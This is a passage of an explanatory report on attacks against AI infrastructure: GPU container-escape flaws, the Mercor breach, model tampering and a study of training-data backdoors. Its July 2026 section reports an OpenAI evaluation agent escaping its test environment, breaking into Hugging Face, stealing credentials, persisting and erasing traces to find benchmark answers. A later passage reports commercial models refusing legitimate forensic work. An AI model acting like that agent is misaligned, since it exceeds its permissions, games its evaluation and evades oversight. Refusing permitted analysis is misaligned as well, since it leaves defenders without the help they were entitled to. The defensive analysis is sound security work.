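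### A file that changed after the check

The toolkit's first serious flaw, CVE-2024-0132, is a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

Some images carry their own NVIDIA libraries for compatibility. The toolkit looked up the locations of these files, then mounted them one at a time, making each available at a second location in the container. Wiz built an image in which mounting the first item changed what was at the second item's path. The toolkit had found an ordinary file there during the lookup, but when it mounted the second item, the path held a link out of the container. The toolkit followed the link and mounted the host's whole file system.

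The container had read-only access to the host's files, including the socket through which programs send instructions to Docker. Read-only access doesn't prevent a program from using a socket, so Wiz was able to use this one to start a privileged container with full control of the host.

Wiz also found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers. In some cases, a customer could use it to take over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared with other customers.

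NVIDIA published a fix for CVE-2024-0132 in September 2024. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 as affected, and Wiz's *CVE-2024-0132* recommends version 1.16.2. But the security company Trend Micro examined the fix that October and found that a crafted container could still reach the host's files. NVIDIA numbered the remaining flaw CVE-2025-23359 and fixed it in version 1.17.4, which by default no longer mounts the image's libraries in the standard location. An administrator can restore the old behaviour, but Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* warns that this makes the toolkit vulnerable again.

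Companies that updated promptly in 2024 were therefore still exposed until early 2025. Others may have waited much longer for even the first fix. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260216175* (2026) records a February 2026 update for SUSE, a Linux distribution, that covers the original flaw and came about 17 months after NVIDIA's.

### A setting that the hook inherited

The next escape, CVE-2025-23266, needed no careful timing. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA in May 2025 through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. A container image can define environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's privileged hooks ran on the host but inherited these variables from the image. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library of code. With a three-line build file, an attacker could create an image that set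 this variable and made the hook load a malicious library from the image. The library's code then ran with full control of the host.

NVIDIA announced the flaw on 15 July 2025, along with a related one, CVE-2025-23267. In the second, according to liyajie's *CVE-2025-23267* (2025), a hook followed a misleading link in a crafted image.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another check-then-use flaw in the toolkit, the same type of error as in 2024, published on 1 July 2026 and rated 8.5 out of 10 for severity. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so users had to install the new version. Amazon's Linux distribution received the new version on 20 July, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026).

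| Flaw | Public since | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed toolkit version | Affected GPU Operator versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) | Up to 24.6.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Early 2025 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | Before 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2025-23267 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Up to 26.3.1 |

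Wiz's report lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266, but this seems to be a mistake. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists only versions up to 25.3.0 as affected, and a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, names 25.3.1 as the fixed version. The original 2024 flaw did not affect containers that requested their GPUs through a newer standard called the Container Device Interface.

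None of these disclosed flaws has publicly known victims, although Wiz demonstrated two of them in full. The evidence that nobody exploited them is weak. The record for CVE-2025-23266 in MITRE's CVE catalogue includes a US government assessment that lists exploitation as "none", but it dates from 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz published its method. Cybersecurity Help's *Untrusted search path in NVIDIA GPU Operator and NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2025) notes that a public exploit exists.

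That entry also rates the flaw's severity as low, while Wiz gives it 9.0 out of 10. The low rating is based on the assumption that the attacker already has access to the machine. That may suit a company whose staff run only images they built themselves, but a service that runs customers' images gives every customer that access. A company can also let an attacker in by running a poisoned public image. Wiz therefore advises administrators to first update machines that run untrusted or public images, whether or not they are exposed to the internet.

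### The break-in at NHN Cloud

The clearest real-world case involves NVIDIA's driver, which is separate from the toolkit. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, disclosed on 6 December 2026 that an attacker had exploited the driver to get into a container. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines and keep them apart. Some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with an outside system.

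Sina's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026), a report from the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, dates the first attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. NHN Cloud was still working out when the attacker got in and had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

NHN Cloud did not explain how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. A flaw in the GPU driver could have been enough, because part of the driver runs in the host's kernel. But ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) mentions that NHN Cloud also disabled the interface of a compromised management tool, and the attacker could plausibly have used that tool instead. NVIDIA had disclosed five serious driver flaws on 30 September, but nobody has said whether the attacker used any of them. The case shows that attackers now target GPU drivers in shared data centres, but it does not yet show that a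 driver flaw alone broke the isolation between customers.

### What Wiz reached at Hugging Face and Replicate

An intruder can sometimes reach other customers without breaking the container. Wiz showed this in 2024 at two services that run models for the public.

Wiz uploaded a model containing a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face, and the hosted inference service ran the file's code when it loaded the model. The code ran in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster that many customers shared. The pod could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, so Wiz obtained the underlying machine's credentials and used them to log in to the cluster. With the machine's permissions, Wiz could read secrets that might have given it access to other customers' models.

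Replicate runs models that customers supply as containers. Wiz uploaded a malicious container and found that it shared a network with one of Replicate's own containers, which kept an open, authenticated connection to a queue of requests from many customers. Wiz could insert commands into that connection, which would have let an attacker read or alter other customers' requests and results.

Hugging Face and Replicate both have to run strangers' code, and the damage came from what that code could reach once it ran. A scanner that rejected a few bad uploads would not have solved the problem, and a stronger container would not have helped in either case. The remedy for a fault like Hugging Face's is to block pods from the metadata service or give the machine's role fewer rights, and the remedy for one like Replicate's is to keep customers' containers off the provider's internal network. Both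 companies fixed the weaknesses before Wiz published its findings.

In its July 2025 report, Wiz says it showed a few months earlier that container escapes exposed sensitive customer data at Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean.

### Choosing a stronger wall

Wiz concludes that a shared service should never rely on containers alone to separate customers, and needs at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. The main options differ in what they share with the host and in their overhead.

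| Method | What the job shares | What can still get through | Main cost for GPU work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel, GPU driver and setup hooks | Flaws in any of these | Very little |
| Sandboxed container | GPU driver and setup hooks; limited contact with the kernel | Flaws in the hooks, the driver or the sandbox | Slower requests to the operating system |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | Hypervisor and physical machine | Flaws in the hypervisor or the host's kernel | A whole GPU for each virtual machine |
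| Virtual machine with a shared GPU | The above, plus GPU-sharing software | Flaws in the sharing software as well | Some speed, and a share of GPU memory |
| Dedicated node | Nothing on the machine with other customers | Stolen credentials and open network routes | Idle GPUs |

Google's gVisor, the best-known sandbox, handles most of a container's requests in a partial substitute for the kernel, which makes flaws in the host's real kernel harder to reach. But gVisor supports NVIDIA's toolkit, whose hooks run on the host, outside the sandbox. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could mount the host's files in a gVisor container too, although the exploit's last step, through Docker's socket, needed changes to work on some Linux distributions. For GPU jobs, the sandbox therefore adds much less protection against flaws in the toolkit than against flaws in the kernel.

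A virtual machine has its own kernel. If it also has its own GPU, it can run its own copy of the driver and the toolkit, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside it controls only that virtual machine. Providers that divide a GPU among several virtual machines need extra software on the host, and a customer can attack that software. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's version that might have let a malicious virtual machine run code through it. A US government assessment from August 2025 listed no exploitation of the flaw.

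Virtual machines can fail to contain an intruder even when no GPU is involved. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a Linux flaw let a virtual machine read its host's memory in the live service of Vercel, a web hosting company. Attempts to take over the host succeeded only in laboratory tests. Such escapes are still harder to find than the toolkit flaws, one of which could be exploited with three lines in a build file.

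An intruder may also be able to escape a container through the GPU's memory. A Rowhammer attack accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a demonstration of such an attack, which defeated error correction on a workstation card with GDDR6 memory and gained full control of the host. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 use a different kind of memory, so the result doesn't automatically apply to them.

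Wiz recommends virtual machines but does not measure how much they slow GPU work. The slowdown should be small for a long training job that spends most of its time calculating on the GPU, and larger for one that constantly reads small files or starts new processes.

The cost of dedicated nodes is easier to estimate, because it depends mostly on how long they sit idle. Oligo says an A100 rents for $3 to $4 an hour, so one that is idle half the time wastes about $13,000 to $17,500 a year. A large customer with steady work may waste very little, but a service that runs thousands of small models for different customers could not afford a machine for each.

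A company that runs only its own jobs already has dedicated machines in this sense, but they do not protect its jobs from each other. A poisoned package that escapes from an experimental notebook can reach the production model on the same machine. The company can get much of the benefit by keeping experiments and untrusted models on separate nodes, with their own limited credentials.

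## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and used them to get into the company's clusters, internal network and source code. It is the most fully documented public case of an uploaded file leading to control of a hub's clusters. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains how the attack worked and which of the company's own configuration mistakes helped it.

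The intruder was an OpenAI evaluation agent that had left its test environment and was looking for the answers to a benchmark. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were about 700 cooperating agents. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, so this was an attack in the wild.

### The record of the attack

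The agent worked from a machine outside Hugging Face. While stopping the attack, the company's staff recovered some of the agent's logs from that machine and matched them with their own. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes their summary of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's online replay of the attack gives the exact total as 17,613, which matches the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

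| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a channel for commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and reaching source control |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and removing traces |

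According to the security company Anzenna, the agent took 4,914 actions in the first two days, before it reached Hugging Face. It took the rest during the roughly two and a half days it spent inside.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) counts only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total, in the three phases that took the agent deeper into the company's systems. The total is therefore a better measure of the agent's persistence than of the damage. Delinea sells credential-management software, so it has an interest in presenting the attack as a credential problem, but the other detailed accounts give the same sequence of events.

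### A dataset that exposed the worker's files

Hugging Face converts the datasets people upload so that others can search them. Programs called workers do this in pods on a Kubernetes cluster. A configuration file in each dataset specifies where the data is and how the worker should load it. The uploader writes this file, so someone outside the company has some control over a program inside its cluster.

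Many companies have similar systems, according to the trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026). Engineers know that a build pipeline runs code, so they give it separate machines, narrow permissions and limited network access. They tend to think dataset processing only handles data, so it often gets none of these protections.

The agent first wrote configurations to make the worker fetch web addresses, including the cloud provider's metadata service. The loading library rejected every attempt because it accepted only Hugging Face's own addresses. But it did not apply this check to files on the worker's own disk.

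The agent reached those files using HDF5, a format for large numerical datasets. An HDF5 file can specify that its raw data is stored in another file. The agent uploaded three HDF5 files that pointed to local files on the worker. One of the local files held the worker's environment variables, and the other two held parts of its source code. The worker read the local files and returned their contents as if they were the dataset.

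This step ran no code, although Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had at first described both of the agent's ways in as code execution. The agent needed only the worker's permission to read its own settings, a permission most programs have. The harm came from what the company had stored in those settings, including AWS keys and a permanent password for an internal database. The source code also showed how the worker turned a configuration into actions, which probably helped the agent exploit the next flaw.

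### A template that ran code

The same loader passed part of the configuration to Jinja2, a Python tool that builds text from templates and evaluates any expressions in them. The agent put an expression in a field meant for a number that gives the position of some data in a file. Jinja2 evaluated the expression, which let the agent run any Python code in a production pod.

The agent still had no direct network connection to the pod. It sent commands as dataset configurations and collected the results through Hugging Face's public interface and from datasets it had created for the purpose. It also passed data through text-sharing sites and a service that records web requests. Because these were all legitimate public services, a filter that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would not have stopped the traffic.

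### From one pod to the whole machine

At 10:10 UTC on 11 July, the agent read the pod's service account token, which Kubernetes puts in pods by default, and began to query the cluster. Less than ten hours later, it had full control of the machine underneath. It did not need another software flaw to get there, because the cluster's settings allowed each step:

1. Pods could reach the metadata service. The agent used it to get the temporary AWS credentials of the machine the pod ran on, which had more rights than the pod.
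2. The cluster accepted those AWS credentials as proof of the machine's identity, so the agent could log in to Kubernetes as the machine.
3. Machines could request tokens for service accounts. The agent requested tokens for the storage driver, a program that connects pods to their storage, and received ones that lasted 24 hours.
4. The storage driver's account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule rejected dangerous ones. The agent created a privileged pod with access to the machine's files, which gave it full control by 19:53.

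Wiz had already used the metadata service to get into a shared Hugging Face cluster in 2024. Hugging Face fixed the weakness that Wiz reported but, according to noze, did not block pods' access to the metadata service across this cluster until after the 2026 attack. Microsoft notes that AI pods have legitimate reasons to request credentials from the service, so a thief's request is hard to tell from routine traffic.

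Token requests are an ordinary part of Kubernetes too, because each machine must supply its pods with tokens. In separate research, the security company Calif showed that an intruder with a machine's identity can get tokens for any pod on it. An intruder who enters through an unimportant pod can therefore gain the rights of the most powerful pod on the same machine.

The agent requested a pod with almost no isolation, and Kubernetes created it. The result was the same as a container escape, but the agent did not have to break the container's isolation.

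The agent then set up self-restarting pods on eleven machines, so deleting the pods would not have removed it. Akeyless, another seller of credential management software, reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers between 11 and 13 July. The higher figure may include servers where the agents could run commands but did not have full control.

### One object with 136 keys

Six minutes after taking over the first machine, the agent logged in to an internal database used for processing datasets. It used the permanent password from the worker's environment variables.

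Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agent read the secrets stored in the cluster. One secret object held 136 keys. Kubernetes controls access to the object as a whole, so an account that needed one key could read all 136. Encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped, because Kubernetes decrypts them for any account with permission to read them. Hugging Face said that everything that followed, that day and the next, stemmed from this step.

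One of the keys belonged to an internal connector, a service that gave access to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for the connector on many clusters and put it in a Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. A single request to the connector also returned a full list of the clusters it served. At 22:43 the agent gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second. It then reached most of the others that accepted the credential.

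The one-second figure covers only those two logins. The agent took about twelve and a half hours to get from the first pod's token to control of several clusters, and nearly three of those hours came after it had taken over the first machine. An intruder who already held the connector's credential could have skipped all of that.

The agent also found the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens for its services. A stolen token eventually expires, but anyone with the signing key can make new ones. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that forging a token this way leaves no record at the service that normally issues them. Hugging Face saw the agent use forged tokens only to read the company's own private datasets. It is unclear whose data the forged tokens could have opened, because a service may check more than the signature.

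### The internal network and source control

Another of the 136 keys could add devices to the company's private network. The key carried a label meant for automated build machines, and the network let any device with that label reach the internal build systems. At 21:23 on 11 July, the agent added a machine it controlled. The next day it joined the network from outside Hugging Face.

The agent used this key to enrol devices 181 times in total. noze describes 181 as the number of devices the agent reached, but Delinea and Anzenna describe it as the number of enrolments, which better fits a record of one key's use.

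According to noze, the agent also reached the company's source control through the private network on 12 July. There it used the token of a GitHub App, a type of automated account. The token had permission to change code and open pull requests in what Hugging Face calls "a small subset of internal repositories".

The agent opened a pull request aimed at the build pipeline. A rule limiting what the pipeline may execute blocked malicious changes to the build scripts, and nothing the agent wrote reached released software.

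If this had worked, Hugging Face's pipeline could have built and published malicious code, as LiteLLM's did three months later. A malicious release of Transformers or Diffusers could have run on users' machines even if they loaded only safetensors files and left `trust_remote_code` off. A change to the hub's software might have let an attacker replace files as users downloaded them.

How close the agent came to any of this depends on which repositories the token covered. The Transformers source code is in a public repository, which a token for a few internal repositories may not have covered.

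### Why the response was slow

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack while it was happening. Several systems recorded suspicious activity, and AI tools correctly linked the signals to a single intrusion. But the tools did not rate the alert as critical, so they never called the engineers on duty. The busiest part of the attack also fell on a weekend.

noze attributes the delay to a failure to combine the signals. Delinea and Anzenna quote Hugging Face's explanation more closely, and in their versions the tools combined the signals but failed to escalate the alert. Anzenna adds that the company has not said when the tools recognised the attack, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the mistake cost.

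The staff eventually traced the intrusion to the flawed template code. They shut that code down and cut off the agent's network access. The agent's last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

The attack's volume also made it hard to follow. The few successful steps were scattered among thousands of failures, and the agent kept returning to earlier leads and moving to new channels. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, lists some signs that the attacker was not human, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded and following skilled moves with malformed commands.

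Hugging Face's staff needed AI to reconstruct the attack, but the commercial models they tried first refused much of the work. The logs were full of attack code, and the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable did not distinguish studying an exploit from launching one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

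### What the agent reached and what remains uncertain

The agent read five customer datasets. Their names and files suggest that they contained challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, two cybersecurity benchmarks. The only customer records it read were data about search queries on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site), and verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

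Some of the company's access rules did block the agent, which makes these findings more credible. The hub's main database accepted connections only from approved addresses, and the agent's two attempts to connect timed out. Every request to change cloud resources through the machine's AWS role was denied. Delinea also counts 84 denied operations against the company's credential store and cluster keys.

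The agent marked its destructive cloud requests as dry runs, which test whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. Hugging Face therefore thinks the agent was finding out what it could do, not trying to cause damage.

The evidence about packages and images is fairly strong, because Hugging Face compared their hashes with the expected ones and they matched. But a matching hash, like the genuine signature on LiteLLM's October release, cannot show that the source code was clean. For that, Hugging Face relies on a separate review, which found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes.

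That result is hard to reconcile with the agent's pull request, since a pull request normally proposes at least one commit from a branch. The review may have looked only for changes that remained in the repositories or entered the main code. The safer conclusion is that no malicious change reached users.

The evidence about data is weaker. The internal database's audit log shows no changes by the machines the agent controlled. Network records rule out a bulk transfer, but a small theft might not stand out in them.

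The logs are also incomplete, because the staff recovered only part of the agent's own record and the agent spent some of its last day removing traces. The agent had also compressed and scrambled its data, so the first automated scan found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets. The staff found the rest after working out the encoding with a key the agent had left in its logs.

Other people may also have copies of what the agent took. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes two public repositories where the agent left tools, command results and stolen files. Through its monitoring, HiddenLayer listed 547 items there and retrieved 510. Anyone else who found the repositories could also have downloaded items from them, and Hugging Face's logs of the agent's actions would not necessarily show those downloads.

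Most of the findings about Hugging Face's systems come from Hugging Face itself. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to InfoQ. They gave an outside account of how the agents behaved but did not independently examine Hugging Face's clusters.

### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face closed both flaws in the dataset loader and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. Other changes dealt with the permissions and credentials that the agent had used:

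- It blocked all pods from the metadata service.
- It replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agent had not reached.
- It gave more of its programs short-lived credentials tied to their own identity, so they no longer needed stored passwords.
- It shut down the shared connector and began to rebuild it.
- It tightened the rules on what its clusters may run.
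- It promised stricter limits on where credentials can be used from, and a tool that flags tokens used from unexpected places.
- It changed its alerts so that a serious one calls an engineer within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face seems to have restricted privileged pods, which had let the agent take over the first machine. Anzenna objects that the repairs listed in the technical timeline include no rule against such pods, but Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions "stricter admission controls", which can reject them. It is less clear whether Hugging Face also revoked the storage driver's right to create pods across the cluster.

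The company replaced so many credentials because it could not prove which ones the agent had used. Many were permanent, and several systems shared some of them. Replacing the signing key may not have stopped forged tokens immediately. According to trackr.live, services often keep a copy of the public key they use to check signatures, and they accept tokens signed with the old private key until they update that copy or the tokens expire.

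Some outside evidence suggests that the replacement worked. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found during OpenAI's own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role the next day, according to *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026).

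Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. In May 2024, it had disclosed an earlier incident in which somebody gained unauthorised access to Spaces and might have read some of the secrets users stored there, such as API keys for their applications. It revoked the access tokens it found among those secrets and advised users to replace the rest.

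## What attackers took, and what could be altered unseen

Intruders who entered AI systems through open-source software took computing time, credentials and training data, and may have taken model weights. The evidence is much better for computing time and credentials. Security researchers can watch a cryptocurrency miner run, and stolen keys turn up in criminals' archives, but copying a dataset or model is harder to detect because the original stays in place.

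| Loss | Main real-world cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Ray clusters, PoeLLM botnet, Ultralytics | Strong: researchers observed or analysed the miners |
| Credentials | Trivy and LiteLLM, Lightning, Hugging Face | Strong for the Trivy, LiteLLM and Hugging Face thefts, patchy for later use |
| Training data | Mercor, Fireworks | Victims confirmed access or theft, but not how much |
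| Model weights | Fireworks | Weak: intruders reached some weights, perhaps not through open source |

The table omits the five datasets read at Hugging Face and the models and datasets on Ray clusters, because nobody has shown that attackers copied them. The five Hugging Face datasets seem to have held evaluation data.

The archive of stolen data from March 2026 is better evidence of which credentials attackers took than any description of the malware. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, notes that researchers documented the malware in March but learned only in August what it had collected. Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files in the archive, which confirms that the widely repeated figure of "434,000 pipelines" is a count of files. It also matched 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, an average of about 48 per domain.

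### What a month of stolen GPU time costs

Suppose an intruder takes control of 60 of the 100 A100 GPUs in a company's rented cluster and mines cryptocurrency on them for 30 days. The miner uses 60 × 30 × 24 = 43,200 GPU-hours. At $3 to $4 per GPU-hour, the price Oligo gave in November 2025, the company pays between $129,600 and $172,800 for GPUs it cannot use.

The thief would earn far less. Mining income changes daily with coin prices, but $1 per GPU per day is a reasonable and perhaps generous assumption, because Ethereum, once the main coin for GPU miners, stopped using mining in 2022. At that rate, the thief would make $1,800 in the month, and the company would lose $72 to $96 for every dollar the thief earned. If the company rented its GPUs for only $1.50 an hour each, it would still lose $36 for every dollar.

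An A100 can draw 400 watts, or 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $1.15 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Under these assumptions, even someone who owned the GPU would lose money mining on it unless somebody else paid for the electricity.

The company's real loss depends on what the GPUs would otherwise have done. If they were idle and already paid for, the mining cost the company little. If the cluster automatically rented more machines when it was busy, the company paid extra for all the computing the miner used. In either case, rebuilding the machines and replacing their credentials adds to the cost.

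The low returns from mining may help explain why attackers also look for access to AI models, as the October LiteLLM attacker did. They may be able to sell that access for more than they would earn from mining.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. Mercor used LiteLLM, and the malicious March releases of that software gave an intruder a way into its systems.

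According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which the company sent to affected experts in June, the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. LiteLLM's malicious versions were gone from PyPI by the afternoon of 24 March, so the intruder may have kept access for almost a week afterwards. Mercor does not explain how, but either stolen credentials or the backdoor that the malware installed would have been enough. The notice also describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy better.

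#### What the thieves claimed

Mercor confirmed the breach at the beginning of April and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. By then Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, had claimed to hold Mercor's data. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported that the gang claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that it claimed up to four terabytes. Mercor did not answer either reporter's questions about the gang.

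How Lapsus$ got the data is unclear. Wiz's researchers thought that TeamPCP, which had planted the LiteLLM malware, had recently begun working with the gang. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make a theft of internal data credible but don't establish how much was taken.

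Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's summary of a complaint against the company, breaks down the alleged haul:

- about 211 GB of candidate records, including CVs and Social Security numbers
- about 3 TB of interview recordings and identity documents
- about 939 GB of source code and internal data

These add up to roughly the four terabytes that Lapsus$ claimed, but the complaint's figures came from public reports. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) states the total as Mercor's own finding, then attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. The matching figures therefore do not independently confirm the hackers' claim.

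#### What Mercor found

On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced the results of an investigation with Google's security firm Mandiant and other specialists. It said the breach affected the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts, and did not affect employees' data. It found no sign that anyone had used the data fraudulently.

Mercor gave no number for the subset. A class action filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. That could still be a subset, because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

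More lawsuits followed, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions by late April. Some complaints concern Mercor's ordinary business. According to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, plaintiffs allege that it monitored contractors and used interview recordings to train AI systems without telling them clearly enough. Mercor denies the allegations.

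#### How the customers responded

Within days of Mercor's confirmation, Meta indefinitely suspended its work with the company. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Anthropic did not comment publicly on its exposure, and The Next Web understood that Google was assessing its own.

Teiss reports that Meta later said it had ended its relationship with Mercor after a security review. This seems to conflict with Mercor's June statement that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Mercor may not have counted Meta as a frontier lab, or may have meant only its remaining customers.

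The breach does not seem to have done lasting damage to Mercor's standing with investors. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) reported that by July the company was discussing an investment at twice its October valuation and said it had at least one written offer.

#### Several laboratories' methods in one place

A laboratory has to tell its data supplier which skills it wants to improve, what a good answer looks like and which examples to reject. These instructions reveal part of the laboratory's training method. Mercor worked for several competitors at once, so an intruder could in principle have read and compared their methods in one place. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, argues that rivals would find such methods harder to reproduce than a dataset.

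Nobody has publicly confirmed that the thieves got this material, and Nolan described the reports about customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. Mercor says the effect on customers was "very limited" because many of them work on their own platforms. That is a good reason to think most of the training data was elsewhere, but it is less reassuring about the Slack messages and support tickets, where Mercor's staff may have discussed customers' projects.

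The attackers went from Trivy to LiteLLM and from LiteLLM to Mercor, which held information about its customers. This exposed laboratories that used Mercor even if they had installed nothing malicious themselves, and pinning every package on their own clusters would not have reduced that exposure.

### How an intruder could change a model

An intruder who steals a training job's credentials can often write to the company's storage as well as read it, and may be able to alter a model at several stages:

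- **Training data.** The intruder adds or edits documents in the company's storage before training starts, and the model learns from them along with everything else.
- **Checkpoints.** If the intruder replaces a saved copy, a job that resumes after a failure may continue from the altered one.
- **Finished weights.** The intruder changes the file that the company's servers load, which affects users without any further training.

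A malicious package could do the same without touching stored files. Code that starts inside the training program, as the Lightning malware did, could alter the data in memory before it reaches the model, and the files on disk would still match their hashes.

In a 2023 demonstration called *PoisonGPT*, the French company Mithril Security edited the finished weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary performance test would not have exposed the edit.

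Theft is easier to notice than tampering because it usually produces some outside sign, such as a large transfer, a ransom demand or a file for sale. A saboteur has no reason to announce a change, and the altered model keeps working. Engineers also expect weights to change during training, and two runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights. A hash reveals tampering only if someone recorded the original hash beforehand and kept it where the intruder could not replace it.

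Reading samples of the data would rarely reveal malicious documents. If 250 of a dataset's 260 million documents were malicious, a team that read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of them. An automatic filter can check every document, but its designers have to know what to look for.

### The 250-document study

Those 250 documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

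Many earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are trained on more text. The researchers tested this assumption by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

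The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. They varied the amount of clean data for the two smallest model sizes and trained each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

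A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required the same share of the largest model's data as of the smallest's, it would have taken about 5,400 documents.

The main experiment tested a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish. Gibberish is easy to measure and for a user to notice, but an attacker would probably want something more useful, such as insecure code or leaked data. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones and had not had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the researchers taught existing assistants to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and again the number of malicious examples mattered more than their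 share of the training data. This makes the result more relevant to companies that adapt public models, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could plant any behaviour in any model.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Documents posted on the web get there only if the developer collects them and they pass its filters. An intruder with write access to the developer's prepared data can skip both steps.

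#### Later results

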